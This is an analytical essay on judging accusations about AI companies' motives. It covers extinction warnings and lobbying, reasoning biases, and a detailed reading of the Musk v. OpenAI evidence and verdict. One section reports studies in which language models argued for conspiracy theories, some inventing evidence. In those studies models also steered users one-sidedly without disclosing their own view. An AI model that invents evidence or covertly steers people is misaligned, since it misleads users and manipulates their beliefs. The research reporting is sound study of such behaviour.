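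Sacks thinks the companies want regulation, and Kayser-Bril thinks they want to avoid it. If an analyst combines these views into the claim that the companies are "shaping regulation", no behaviour could count against it, because lobbying for a law and lobbying against it would both confirm it. The two views can be partly reconciled if a company prefers rules on hypothetical future models, which it can help to write and which small rivals will struggle to meet, to rules on products it already sells. This claim is more definite than either critic's, and lobbying records could refute it.

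#### What to drop and what to keep

Fear of AI is much older than the AI companies, so the claim that they invented it is the weakest version of the accusation. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, although he was already investing in start-ups and so was not a disinterested observer. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger.

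The strongest version of the claim also doesn't need a secret agreement between the companies. Kayser-Bril mentions this possibility but thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

The accusation also doesn't require that the warnings succeeded in distracting the public, and the evidence on whether they did is fairly unfavourable to the critics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, which found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiment tested only individuals' opinions, so legislators and funders might still have shifted their attention. But a company can attempt a distraction that fails, so a result about the warnings' effect is little evidence of their purpose.

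What should stay is the reason people care. If self-interest decides when executives warn and which remedies they recommend, legislators should be wary of the urgency and of the remedies, even if the danger is real. In the form of a well-stated claim:

> In June 2026, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic who sincerely feared an AI catastrophe chose when to warn of it, and which remedies to propose, in order to help their companies.

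This is a weaker claim about the executives' dishonesty than the invented version, so it is harder to refute. But it still implies that the executives would have kept quiet, or proposed something else, if the warning had been bad for business.

#### The evidence for it

Critics mention the timing in June most often, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company issues a prominent warning about once a month, on no particular schedule. The chance that at least one will fall in any given fortnight is about 37%. Even if a company that wanted to impress investors were certain to issue a warning in the fortnight around its filing, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.37, or about 2.7. OpenAI's warning adds less than that, because it came only days after Anthropic's and may have been a response to it. The Star also notes that OpenAI has been asking since 2023, long before it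 filed to sell shares, for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capabilities.

The content of the warnings fits the accusation somewhat better. To an investor, a prediction that AI will soon do its own research is also a prediction about the value of OpenAI, which treats automating AI research as a goal. Anthropic would pause only if no competitor took advantage of the pause, and few people expect that condition to be met soon. Meanwhile, both companies release new models every four to six weeks. But someone who sincerely wanted a pause might insist on the same condition, because a company that stops alone loses its influence without removing the danger.

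The same reply weakens Kayser-Bril's main example. In March 2023, executives including Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, and he points out that none of them kept to it. But a signatory who wanted everyone to stop together had no obligation to stop alone. The example still counts against Musk, who had incorporated xAI a couple of weeks before the letter was published. It counts less against OpenAI and Anthropic, because Altman and Dario Amodei did not sign.

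Kayser-Bril also says that official documents from before the boom, such as American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. At least one White House report from October 2016 did discuss machines escaping human control, but it advised that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy. So he is right that officials took extinction much less seriously then. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was quoting the AI companies' warning of extinction and praising the voluntary rules they had drawn up in the United States. That shows the warning was useful to the companies, but not that they issued it for that reason, and AI had also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2023.

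The critics could make a better case from occasions when the companies' stated fears conflicted with their interests. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, saying that such rules should be national. In May 2023 Altman had suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license powerful models. Two years later, with an administration less sympathetic to regulation in office and much more powerful models on sale, he told another committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He may have changed his mind about what works, but his proposals followed the company's interests when these conflicted with its stated fears, as we would expect if the claim were true.

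Anthropic's record on SB 1047 fits the claim less well. It asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then told the governor that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered xAI. Either may have had other reasons, but a judgement about "the AI companies" would misdescribe at least one of the three.

#### The case for the denial

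The denial also has a weak version, that nobody at these companies ever thinks about publicity. In a stronger version, press officers choose the day and polish the wording, but the executives would have issued much the same warnings and proposals if there had been no shares to sell. They had an obvious reason to talk about self-improving AI in June 2026, because they expected it within a couple of years. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to be frank about its risks, since shareholders can sue over the ones it hid.

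Large technology companies that play down the danger also support the denial. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismissed the risk of extinction throughout the boom. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly every AI developer, has complained that frightening talk about AI does harm. Google's Sundar Pichai said that the biggest risk could be missing out. If fear helped sell AI, these companies would presumably use it too. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always minimised its catastrophic risks, and calls the AI companies' approach radically new. A simpler explanation is that no industry had tried it before because telling customers your product may kill them is bad marketing, and that the AI executives who give this warning do so because they believe it.

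Defenders of the accusation can reply that warnings may suit a company that sells itself as careful, or that can afford to comply with strict rules, while a chip maker loses from any slowdown. This narrows the accusation from "fear sells AI" to "fear helps some companies", which is more plausible. The same reasoning applies to Huang, whose reassurance serves Nvidia at least as well as Amodei's warnings serve Anthropic. Anyone who discounts self-serving statements has to discount both.

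The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For each alleged effect of the warnings, it examines whether the effect exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from those harms. Critics say, for example, that the warnings attracted investment. The paper suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the investment then made people worry about where AI was heading.

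#### What each version predicts

| Observation | The fear is invented | The fear is sincere but voiced to suit the company | The fear is sincere and voiced regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' private messages | They dismiss the danger | They discuss the danger, and when it would pay to mention it | They discuss the danger |
| Their views before they had an AI company | No sign of worry | Some sign of worry | Some sign of worry |
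| A strict safety law that would bind the company | They oppose it | They oppose it or ask for loopholes | They support it, or oppose it for reasons that fit their fears |
| A month when a warning would hurt the company | Silence | Silence, or softer wording | The same warning |
| Insiders who leave and give up their shares | They drop the subject | They go on warning | They go on warning |

Altman's 2015 essay and the continued warnings from people who left OpenAI and Google are hard to reconcile with the claim that the fear is invented. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement would also be odd if he were part of a marketing campaign. But executives can be sincerely afraid and still time their warnings to suit the company, and this evidence doesn't show whether they do. How companies respond to strict laws, and whether they still warn when it is inconvenient, can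 help answer that. On the evidence here, OpenAI looks more opportunistic than Anthropic. The June 2026 warnings settle very little, because both fear and self-interest gave the companies a reason to speak then.

### Explaining an accusation makes it more believable

Someone who has just built a careful case for an accusation is likely to believe it more than before, even if they found no new evidence. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz that demonstrated this effect. Participants read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained in writing why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they afterwards thought the patient was more likely to do whatever they had explained.

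Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the studies of this effect and concluded that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, even if they don't write an explanation. While they assume the hypothesis is true, as people do when they steelman a claim, they look for different information, interpret the evidence in light of the hypothesis, and neglect the alternatives.

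The effect can be large. Hirt and Markman gave students information about two firefighters, one successful and one not, including four answers each from a test of whether they preferred risky or cautious actions. Both firefighters had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the data contained no relationship between taking risks and success. Some students then had to explain why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. Finally, the students estimated the real correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1:

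| What the students explained | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (they did arithmetic instead) | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers would do better | 0.65 |
| Why risk-takers would do worse | −0.17 |
| Two different possibilities, one after the other | 0.26 to 0.33 |

The students who had explained only one possibility were about as confident as everyone else, so they didn't notice that the exercise had influenced them.

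The remedy is to explain a second possibility too. Students in the experiment who did this gave almost the same estimates as those who had explained nothing. The second possibility didn't have to be the opposite of the first, and the order made no difference. In a later experiment in the same paper, the effect depended on how plausible people found the alternative, so refuting an implausible one is unlikely to help. Before deciding whether Anthropic timed its June proposal to help its share sale, an analyst should write out why executives who weren't thinking about the sale might have published it that week, as carefully as the case that they timed it.

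Explaining both sides only returned the students to the belief they would have held without the exercise. The students who explained nothing also saw a correlation of about 0.3 in data that had none, presumably because they already thought of firefighters as people who take risks. An analyst who starts out distrusting AI companies will still distrust them after making a good case for each side.

### Adding a motive makes a claim less probable

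Adding a part to a claim can never make it more probable, because the added part must also be true. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). People often judge the more detailed claim to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether adding a motive makes an accusation seem more likely. They described Mr P., a meek but secretive businessman who travels a great deal, has a conviction for smuggling and is under police investigation, and asked 171 students to rank four possible findings by probability. For half the students, one finding was that Mr P. killed one of his employees. The other half read that he killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second version is less probable because it excludes other motives, such as revenge or self-defence. But 50% of the students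 who read it ranked it above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who read the version without a motive.

In other problems of the same type, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it would explain the act, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't immediately come to mind. The same qualities make an accusation against an AI company interesting to read.

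Expertise offers limited protection. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave an average estimate of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

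The strongest version of the marketing claim is that executives meant to help their companies, and it leaves open how. Someone might try to improve it by adding that the executives wanted to raise the share price, burden smaller rivals with regulation and distract Congress from chatbots' effects on children. The story would then explain more and sound better informed, but it would be less likely to be true, because all three motives would have to be real. Suppose the first motive has a probability of 60%, the second 50% if the first is real, and the third 40% if both are. The whole story then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%.

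Adding evidence for a claim is different from adding to the claim itself. A memo about the share price would make the first motive more probable, whereas a guess about a second motive only adds something else that could be wrong. Because both make a case more persuasive, it helps to list what the claim asserts separately from what supports it. Any assertion without support should be dropped.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. When other students had to say how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate was 25%. It dropped to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. The same method works for motives.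 Of 100 companies that warned about their own product in the month they filed to sell shares, in how many did the executives time the warning for investors? In how many of those did they also want to burden their rivals? It is hard to count this way and end up with more companies in the second group than in the first.

### When the improved claim replaces the original

An analyst who builds a better version of an accusation may wrongly credit it to the people who made the original. Sacks says that Anthropic has a hidden goal of sidelining its competitors. If the evidence shows only that OpenAI's proposals tend to follow its own interests, that doesn't make Sacks right, because he named a different company and a different purpose. Defenders of the companies can make the reverse mistake. They can prove that the fear of extinction is sincere and declare the marketing accusation refuted, without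 addressing the better version, in which sincere people voice their fear when it is convenient.

The remedy is to quote the original claim with its author's name, present the improved version beside it as the analyst's own, and give a separate verdict on each. Bensinger recommends something similar for conversations, where one can say openly that one wants to change the subject to a different claim that the first one brought to mind. If the original author is available, the analyst can also ask whether the improved version is what they meant, though Karnofsky's experience suggests the answer will often be no.

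Analysts also tend to be charitable to only one side. Someone who distrusts Anthropic will build a subtle version of the accusation and compare it with the crudest defence they can find, and an admirer will do the reverse. This bias is harder to notice when judging motives than when judging arguments. Critics who point out that Amodei has shares to sell rarely add that Sacks is a technology investor or that LeCun left Meta to start an AI company of his own. Financial interests don't make any of the three wrong, but if they are a reason to doubt warnings, they are also a reason to doubt reassurances.

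One check is to swap the names and ask whether the analyst would have treated the timing as proof of anything if Nvidia had published a reassuring essay about AI in the week it filed to sell shares. Another is an ideological Turing test, in which the analyst shows the finished defence of the denial to someone who believes it. A believer will usually notice quickly if the best argument is missing. Some organisations also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the conclusion.

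### Language models that argue on request

Anyone can now have a chatbot write the strongest case for an accusation in a few seconds. The case may contain useful arguments, but how convincing it sounds is not evidence that the accusation is true. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Grok. They first made each model choose a side, then asked it in a new conversation for the best good-faith argument for one side or the other. Two other models scored the answers from −4 to +4 according to which side they backed and how strongly. On average, the answers scored 3.87 out of 4 in the requested direction, and the model's own choice had almost no effect. A model that writes a forceful case against OpenAI would have written an equally forceful one for it, so the forcefulness of the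 case has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Those questions had no correct answer, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied claims that are mostly false in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. They define a conspiracy theory as a claim that people secretly coordinated to bring something about, and many accusations against AI companies fit that definition. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. Participants in both experiments also thought the model argued better and gave them more new information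 when it was promoting the theory.

When Costello and colleagues instructed the model to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief fell to about 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories worked roughly as well as before. Part of that drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory instead of for it. Some of the rise remained because a model can mislead people with true statements, by leaving out context or by placing two facts together so that they suggest a third. A list of accurate facts about an AI company's share sale, warnings and lobbying could mislead in the same way.

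Newer models differed sharply. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories by at least 16 points when they were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people who talked to it. In the first experiment, people who heard a rebuttal of the model's false claims ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

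For an analyst, the same flexibility makes a language model good at building both cases. The analyst can instruct it to write the accusation and the denial at the same length, use only accurate statements, and list what each side would rather not mention. The analyst then has to check the facts, since the instruction does not guarantee accuracy. Using more than one model is also better. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe, so one of the two cases may be stronger only because the model agrees with it.

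Asking the model which case is right can mislead the analyst. When users in Pradhan and colleagues' study gave their opinion and asked for help thinking a question through, the models often steered them. They gave one-sided criticism of the user's position 46% of the time if they had chosen the other side themselves, and 16% of the time if they agreed with the user. In 85% of the replies that argued against the user, the model never mentioned having a view of its own. Models are also easy to sway. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 changed its stated belief in up to 72.7% of cases after another party tried to persuade it with relevant information. A model that has just read or written one side's case is therefore a poor judge of it. An analyst who wants a second opinion should start a new conversation and supply both cases without saying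 which one they favour. If the question is about Anthropic, they should also ask a model that Anthropic didn't make.

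## Collecting the evidence and reading it in context

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's origins made public the private notes that co-founder Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote during the months in dispute. Outsiders almost never see this kind of evidence. Musk alleged that Brockman and Sam Altman kept assuring him in 2017 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while they planned to turn it into a business. Some lines in the notes read like a confession, though less so in the longer extracts that OpenAI later published. However, OpenAI chose which extracts to publish.

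Most evidence about AI developers has some form of this problem, because it reaches the public through people who want to make a point with it.

### Sources and how they fail

The table ranks the usual sources roughly by how much they can show about intention. The order would change for other questions. For example, the best way to find out whether a chatbot flatters people is to test it.

| Source | What it is good for | How it usually fails |
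|---|---|---|
| Court records | Genuine documents, and testimony that the other side can challenge | Each side picks its own exhibits, and a complaint contains only allegations |
| Internal messages and notes | What people knew, wanted and feared at the time | Moods and half-formed ideas look like decisions once someone quotes them |
| Leaked documents | Facts that the company wanted to keep private | Nobody supplies the rest of the file |
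| Named former staff | Who made a decision, and what they said in the room | They may have left angry, and they saw only part of the company |
| Product behaviour | What the product does | An accident can look exactly like a policy |
| Company statements | The official position, and admissions that hurt the company | Lawyers and press officers choose the words |
| Anonymous reports | Leads to follow up | Readers can't judge the speaker's motives or position |

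Court records vary widely in reliability. Anyone with a lawyer can file a complaint, whereas an exhibit that both sides accept as genuine is about the most reliable evidence available. Courts also exclude some evidence for procedural reasons. OpenAI's lawyers wanted the jury to hear about a text that Musk allegedly sent Brockman days before the trial, warning that "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America". Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reports that the judge refused because the lawyers should have raised it while Musk was testifying. The text still bears on Musk's motives.

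An anonymous report is much stronger evidence when a document comes with it. In the Washington Post's story about Google DeepMind, the employment contract would have shown that the non-disparagement clause existed even if both unnamed workers had been unreliable.

An analyst should ask who chose to show each item, what that person left out, and, as people often forget, whether the item is independent of the other evidence. At the Musk trial, two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also cited Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

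The testimony of the four former insiders is stronger evidence than one person's word, but much weaker than testimony from four people who had never compared notes. Three of them sat on the same board, and Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that much of the material in his memo to that board about Altman had come from Murati. The concerns that led the board to remove Altman in 2023 are also weak evidence about what he told Musk in 2017. They might raise the prior probability that he misled Musk, but they can't show that he did.

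Repeating evidence doesn't make it stronger. Brockman's notes went from Musk's court filing into news stories, blog posts and a judge's order, so someone who has read the same line in six places still has only one item of evidence.

### Evidence that someone chose to show

Selected evidence is evidence that someone chose to show the analyst. Suppose an estate agent advertises a flat with ten photographs, none of them of the kitchen. All ten are genuine and make the flat look good, but a careful buyer will also wonder why an agent who wants to sell the flat left out the kitchen.

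The fact to explain, then, is that someone showed this item, and not only that the item exists. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reports that the Musk case revealed thousands of pages of internal documents. Suppose that an honest founder under strain writes something that looks damning out of context on one page in a thousand. In 3,000 pages, the chance of at least one such page is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

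A hostile lawyer could therefore almost always find a damning page, whether or not the founder was honest, so producing one proves very little. But if an honest person would write such a line on only one page in a million, the chance of finding it in 3,000 pages falls to about 0.3%, and a thorough search no longer explains the discovery. Arguments about a damning quotation should mostly concern how often innocent people write such things.

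A party's choice of passages can also be informative when the analyst knows what that party wanted. Musk's lawyers had Brockman's notes and wanted to hurt OpenAI, so the lines they used are probably about the worst they had. OpenAI wanted to look honest, so the passages it published from the same notes in its defence are probably about the best. This reasoning only works if the party had plenty to choose from. The trade secret case against OpenAI never reached discovery, so xAI's thin evidence was a weaker indication of what OpenAI's computers contained.

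### What the judge quoted, and how she had to read it

Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Musk gave it about $38 million. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations would pay for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks), and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. The talks went badly, and on 20 September Musk wrote that the others should either go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding them until they had firmly committed to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, that he would like to continue with it.

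These facts come from Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's order of 15 January 2026, available as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which also quotes Brockman's notes at length. The most important notes date from 6 November 2017, when he discussed OpenAI's future with Sutskever and met Musk. He wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight if they converted, and predicted that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". After the meeting he added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

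OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge end a claim without a trial if the undisputed facts leave the other side no way to win. Because Musk opposed the request, Gonzalez Rogers had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to him and draw all justified inferences in his favour. On that basis she wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She was deciding whether a jury could reasonably read them that way, so she would have had to let the claim go ahead even if she found the innocent reading more likely. She added in a footnote that nobody disputed the existence of the facts in the exhibits, though the parties might disagree about their framing.

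In her reasoning, she also made one of Brockman's lines sound harsher than it was. He had written that a commitment would prove to be a lie *if* they were doing a b-corp three months later. She quoted the condition when she set out the facts, but when she explained her decision, she wrote only that he could not say he was committed because that would be "a lie". The "if" counts in Brockman's favour, because someone who had already decided to convert would have had little reason to include it.

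### What the longer extracts change

The next day, OpenAI published *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which set longer passages from the notes beside the quotations from Musk's filing.

One of Musk's quotations means nearly the opposite in context. Musk said in his filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In Brockman's notes of a call that September, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp or an ordinary company. He added that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. Gonzalez Rogers had used the same phrase in her account of the facts, without the words about a transition, so even a judge's order can repeat one party's choice of excerpt.

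This doesn't change what Musk wrote in his email of 20 September, which he apparently sent after the call. By then he had made his money conditional on a commitment to the nonprofit. His earlier interest in a for-profit company makes him look inconsistent, but it has little bearing on whether his co-founders were honest with him afterwards.

The passage about not being able to claim commitment also reads differently in full. Musk's filing presented it as Brockman worrying about how to conceal his plans. In the longer extract, Brockman immediately drafts what they should say instead, "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". That sounds more like someone trying to avoid a false promise than someone preparing one. According to his notes, they then told Musk something fairly close to the draft, that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise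 money there. But neither the draft nor that record of the meeting mentions that they preferred a for-profit, so Musk could easily have got the wrong idea without anyone telling him anything false.

The context helps OpenAI least with the line about Musk's story. The surrounding text shows that Brockman was imagining a future fight over a conversion, not describing a lie he had already told. But he wrote that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had been dishonest about "still wanting to do the for profit", which describes what he wanted at the time of writing. OpenAI comments that this preference "was not a secret" and that Musk and his key staff knew about it. If so, it is hard to see why Brockman thought the accusation would be correct.

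### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI printed an omission mark, "[...]", right after the line about Musk's story. The text resumes with Musk replying to something: "he was like, ok. fundraising is super hard." The order quotes a sentence from the same exhibit that is missing from OpenAI's extracts, where Brockman writes that "we said that we wanted to get more results in the non-profit". It would fit the gap very well. If it belongs there, OpenAI's post arguing that nobody lied to Musk left out the sentence that records what its founders told him. The cut may have been innocent, because the sentence does OpenAI no obvious harm, but readers need to know what the founders said at the meeting to judge whether they lied.

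OpenAI also left out the line about "making the billions" and an earlier one in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In its post, OpenAI was responding to particular quotations and offered "just a few examples", so it had no obligation to print everything. But someone who read only the post would not learn that Brockman had been thinking about his own money.

Part of OpenAI's defence depends on the meaning of "commit". OpenAI says Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicitation agreement, and that they never accepted. That may well be true, but people can refuse to sign a contract and still mislead someone in conversation. Musk was also complaining about ordinary assurances, like Altman's in September. As late as January 2018, according to the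 order, Brockman was telling Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit".

### Brockman's testimony

Brockman testified in May 2026 that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, as Yuan reports in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (2026). Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, drew the opposite conclusion from the same testimony, writing in *What matters (or should matter), at the Musk-OpenAI trial* that Brockman had vividly explained "how he deceived Musk about his commitment to the nonprofit". Brockman denied making a promise, but Marcus may have meant the general impression that Brockman gave. Anyone choosing between the two accounts should read the transcript, since both are selective.

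Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed hardest on the line about $1 billion. Local News Matters reports that Brockman explained that such a sum would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was now worth close to $30 billion and asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Brockman conceded that he had not.

The exchange was effective, but it showed little about 2017, when nobody could have known what OpenAI would be worth. The line itself is better evidence that money was one of the things Brockman wanted, and his explanation doesn't really contradict that. But it isn't evidence of a secret plan, because the founders, including Musk, were openly negotiating a for-profit company at the time, and one proposal would have given Brockman 11%. The order dates the line to September 2017 and quotes him worrying in the same entry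 that Musk's terms would ruin "the economics". Local News Matters dates it to August, which would place it earlier in those negotiations.

Testimony and notes have different weaknesses. Brockman testified under oath, and a hostile lawyer could question him, but he was a defendant with billions of dollars at stake, recalling events from more than eight years earlier. He wrote the notes in 2017, when he had no reason to write for a jury. Where the two conflict, the notes are usually the better guide to what he thought then. His testimony is useful mainly for explaining shorthand in the notes and for admissions he would rather not have made.

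### Why private notes look stronger than they are

Private notes are good evidence of what the writer wanted and worried about on a particular day, because he had nobody to impress. That doesn't make them a reliable record of his plans, since people also use notes to try out ideas, complain and talk themselves out of things.

In the passages that OpenAI quotes from 6 November, Brockman wants a for-profit company and wants Musk out. He also records Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out", and decides he prefers the nonprofit to a merger with Tesla. He ranks a well-funded nonprofit second among three options. After seeing Musk, he writes that it was "definitely the best this meeting could have gone", because they now had a fundraising goal. A lawyer could present almost any of these as Brockman's real intention. Another line, unrelated to those around it, reads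 only "policy gradients", a technique for training AI.

It also matters who "we" refers to in the conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", which comes under a heading about a breakfast between Brockman and Sutskever. In the discussion recorded just above it, Altman said he would prefer to keep Musk involved but that his own views were weakly held. He seemed to care mostly about keeping Brockman and Sutskever motivated. Whatever those two concluded at breakfast, the notes are poor evidence that Altman planned to deceive Musk.

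If the founders had settled on a plan, there should be other traces of it, such as instructions to lawyers, approaches to investors, or the same decision in entries written weeks apart. The entry from a few days later comes closest. It is headed "our plan", but the line quoted from it in FindLaw's text of the order is "maybe we should flip to a for profit".

The founders' next actions are more informative. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a new commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". Scott's email is independent of Brockman's notes, and he wrote it years before anyone sued. It shows that a well-informed outsider thought the plans might surprise the donors, though he evidently didn't know what they had heard. The speed with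 which Altman approached Microsoft fits Musk's account fairly well, but it also fits OpenAI's, in which Musk left because he thought the nonprofit could never raise enough and encouraged the others to find their own way to raise billions.

Altman then sent Musk a draft term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither. Sending the drafts makes it less likely that Altman was hiding the company from him. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the cap on investors' profits, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit.

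Musk's donation record fits his account less well. He made roughly three-quarters of his donations before he left the board, and most of those before the November notes. The rest, just under $10 million, covered rent. If Brockman and Altman were deceiving him in November to get his money, they got relatively little of it that way. They may have had other aims, such as benefiting from his reputation or keeping him from starting a competitor, which they feared he would do.

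This evidence makes it quite likely that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company in November 2017 and were not fully open with Musk about how strongly. There is much weaker evidence that they and Altman had already decided to convert OpenAI and reassured Musk to keep him donating. Musk's lawyers had the notes and a strong reason to quote any line that stated such a plan, but the quotations in the order include no such line.

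Notes as frank as Brockman's may become rarer. In March 2026 another judge ordered OpenAI to give portions of his journal to newspapers and authors suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Executives who saw this will probably stop keeping journals or write them expecting that a jury might read them.

### The verdict

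The trial ended without deciding any of this. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

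The deadlines concerned harm that Musk had suffered, and could have discovered, years before he sued in August 2024. The American Bazaar gives 5 August 2021 as the cut-off for his first claim, breach of charitable trust. A donor who sued when Musk did would have missed that deadline even if OpenAI had deceived him in 2017 and he had worked it out in 2019.

Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". The jurors had rejected Musk's timeline but made no finding about what Brockman or Altman intended. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that the two had enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that the only question was when, but the jury had not decided whether they had done so.

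Even a verdict on the merits might have left the question of intent open. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of the 26 claims in his 2024 complaint, according to Mekelburg and Burnson in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026). To prove fraud, Musk would have had to show that the founders knew their assurances were false. The remaining claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, depended more on the terms of his gifts and how OpenAI used them.

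Musk said he dropped his fraud claims to streamline the case, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). He may also have doubted that he could prove fraud, but that wouldn't necessarily mean he doubted that the founders were dishonest. He would also have had to prove that he relied on their assurances, and he had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled".

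Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit and called the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, thinks such findings can rarely be appealed (Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*). If Musk wins the appeal, the most likely result is another trial, on claims that no longer include fraud.

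## Weighing the evidence between rival explanations

Outsiders have never seen Anthropic's internal messages the way they saw Brockman's notes. When Claude users began complaining in August 2025 that its answers had got worse, their only evidence was the answers, each other's complaints and whatever the company chose to publish. Some suspected that Anthropic was secretly degrading Claude to save computing power. The Decoder reports that others guessed at technical causes such as "quantized" models, which store their numbers less precisely and cost less to run.

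All of these explanations predict complaints, so we can't choose between them based on the complaints alone. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the complaints with the rest of the evidence.

### The complaints of 2025 and Anthropic's answer

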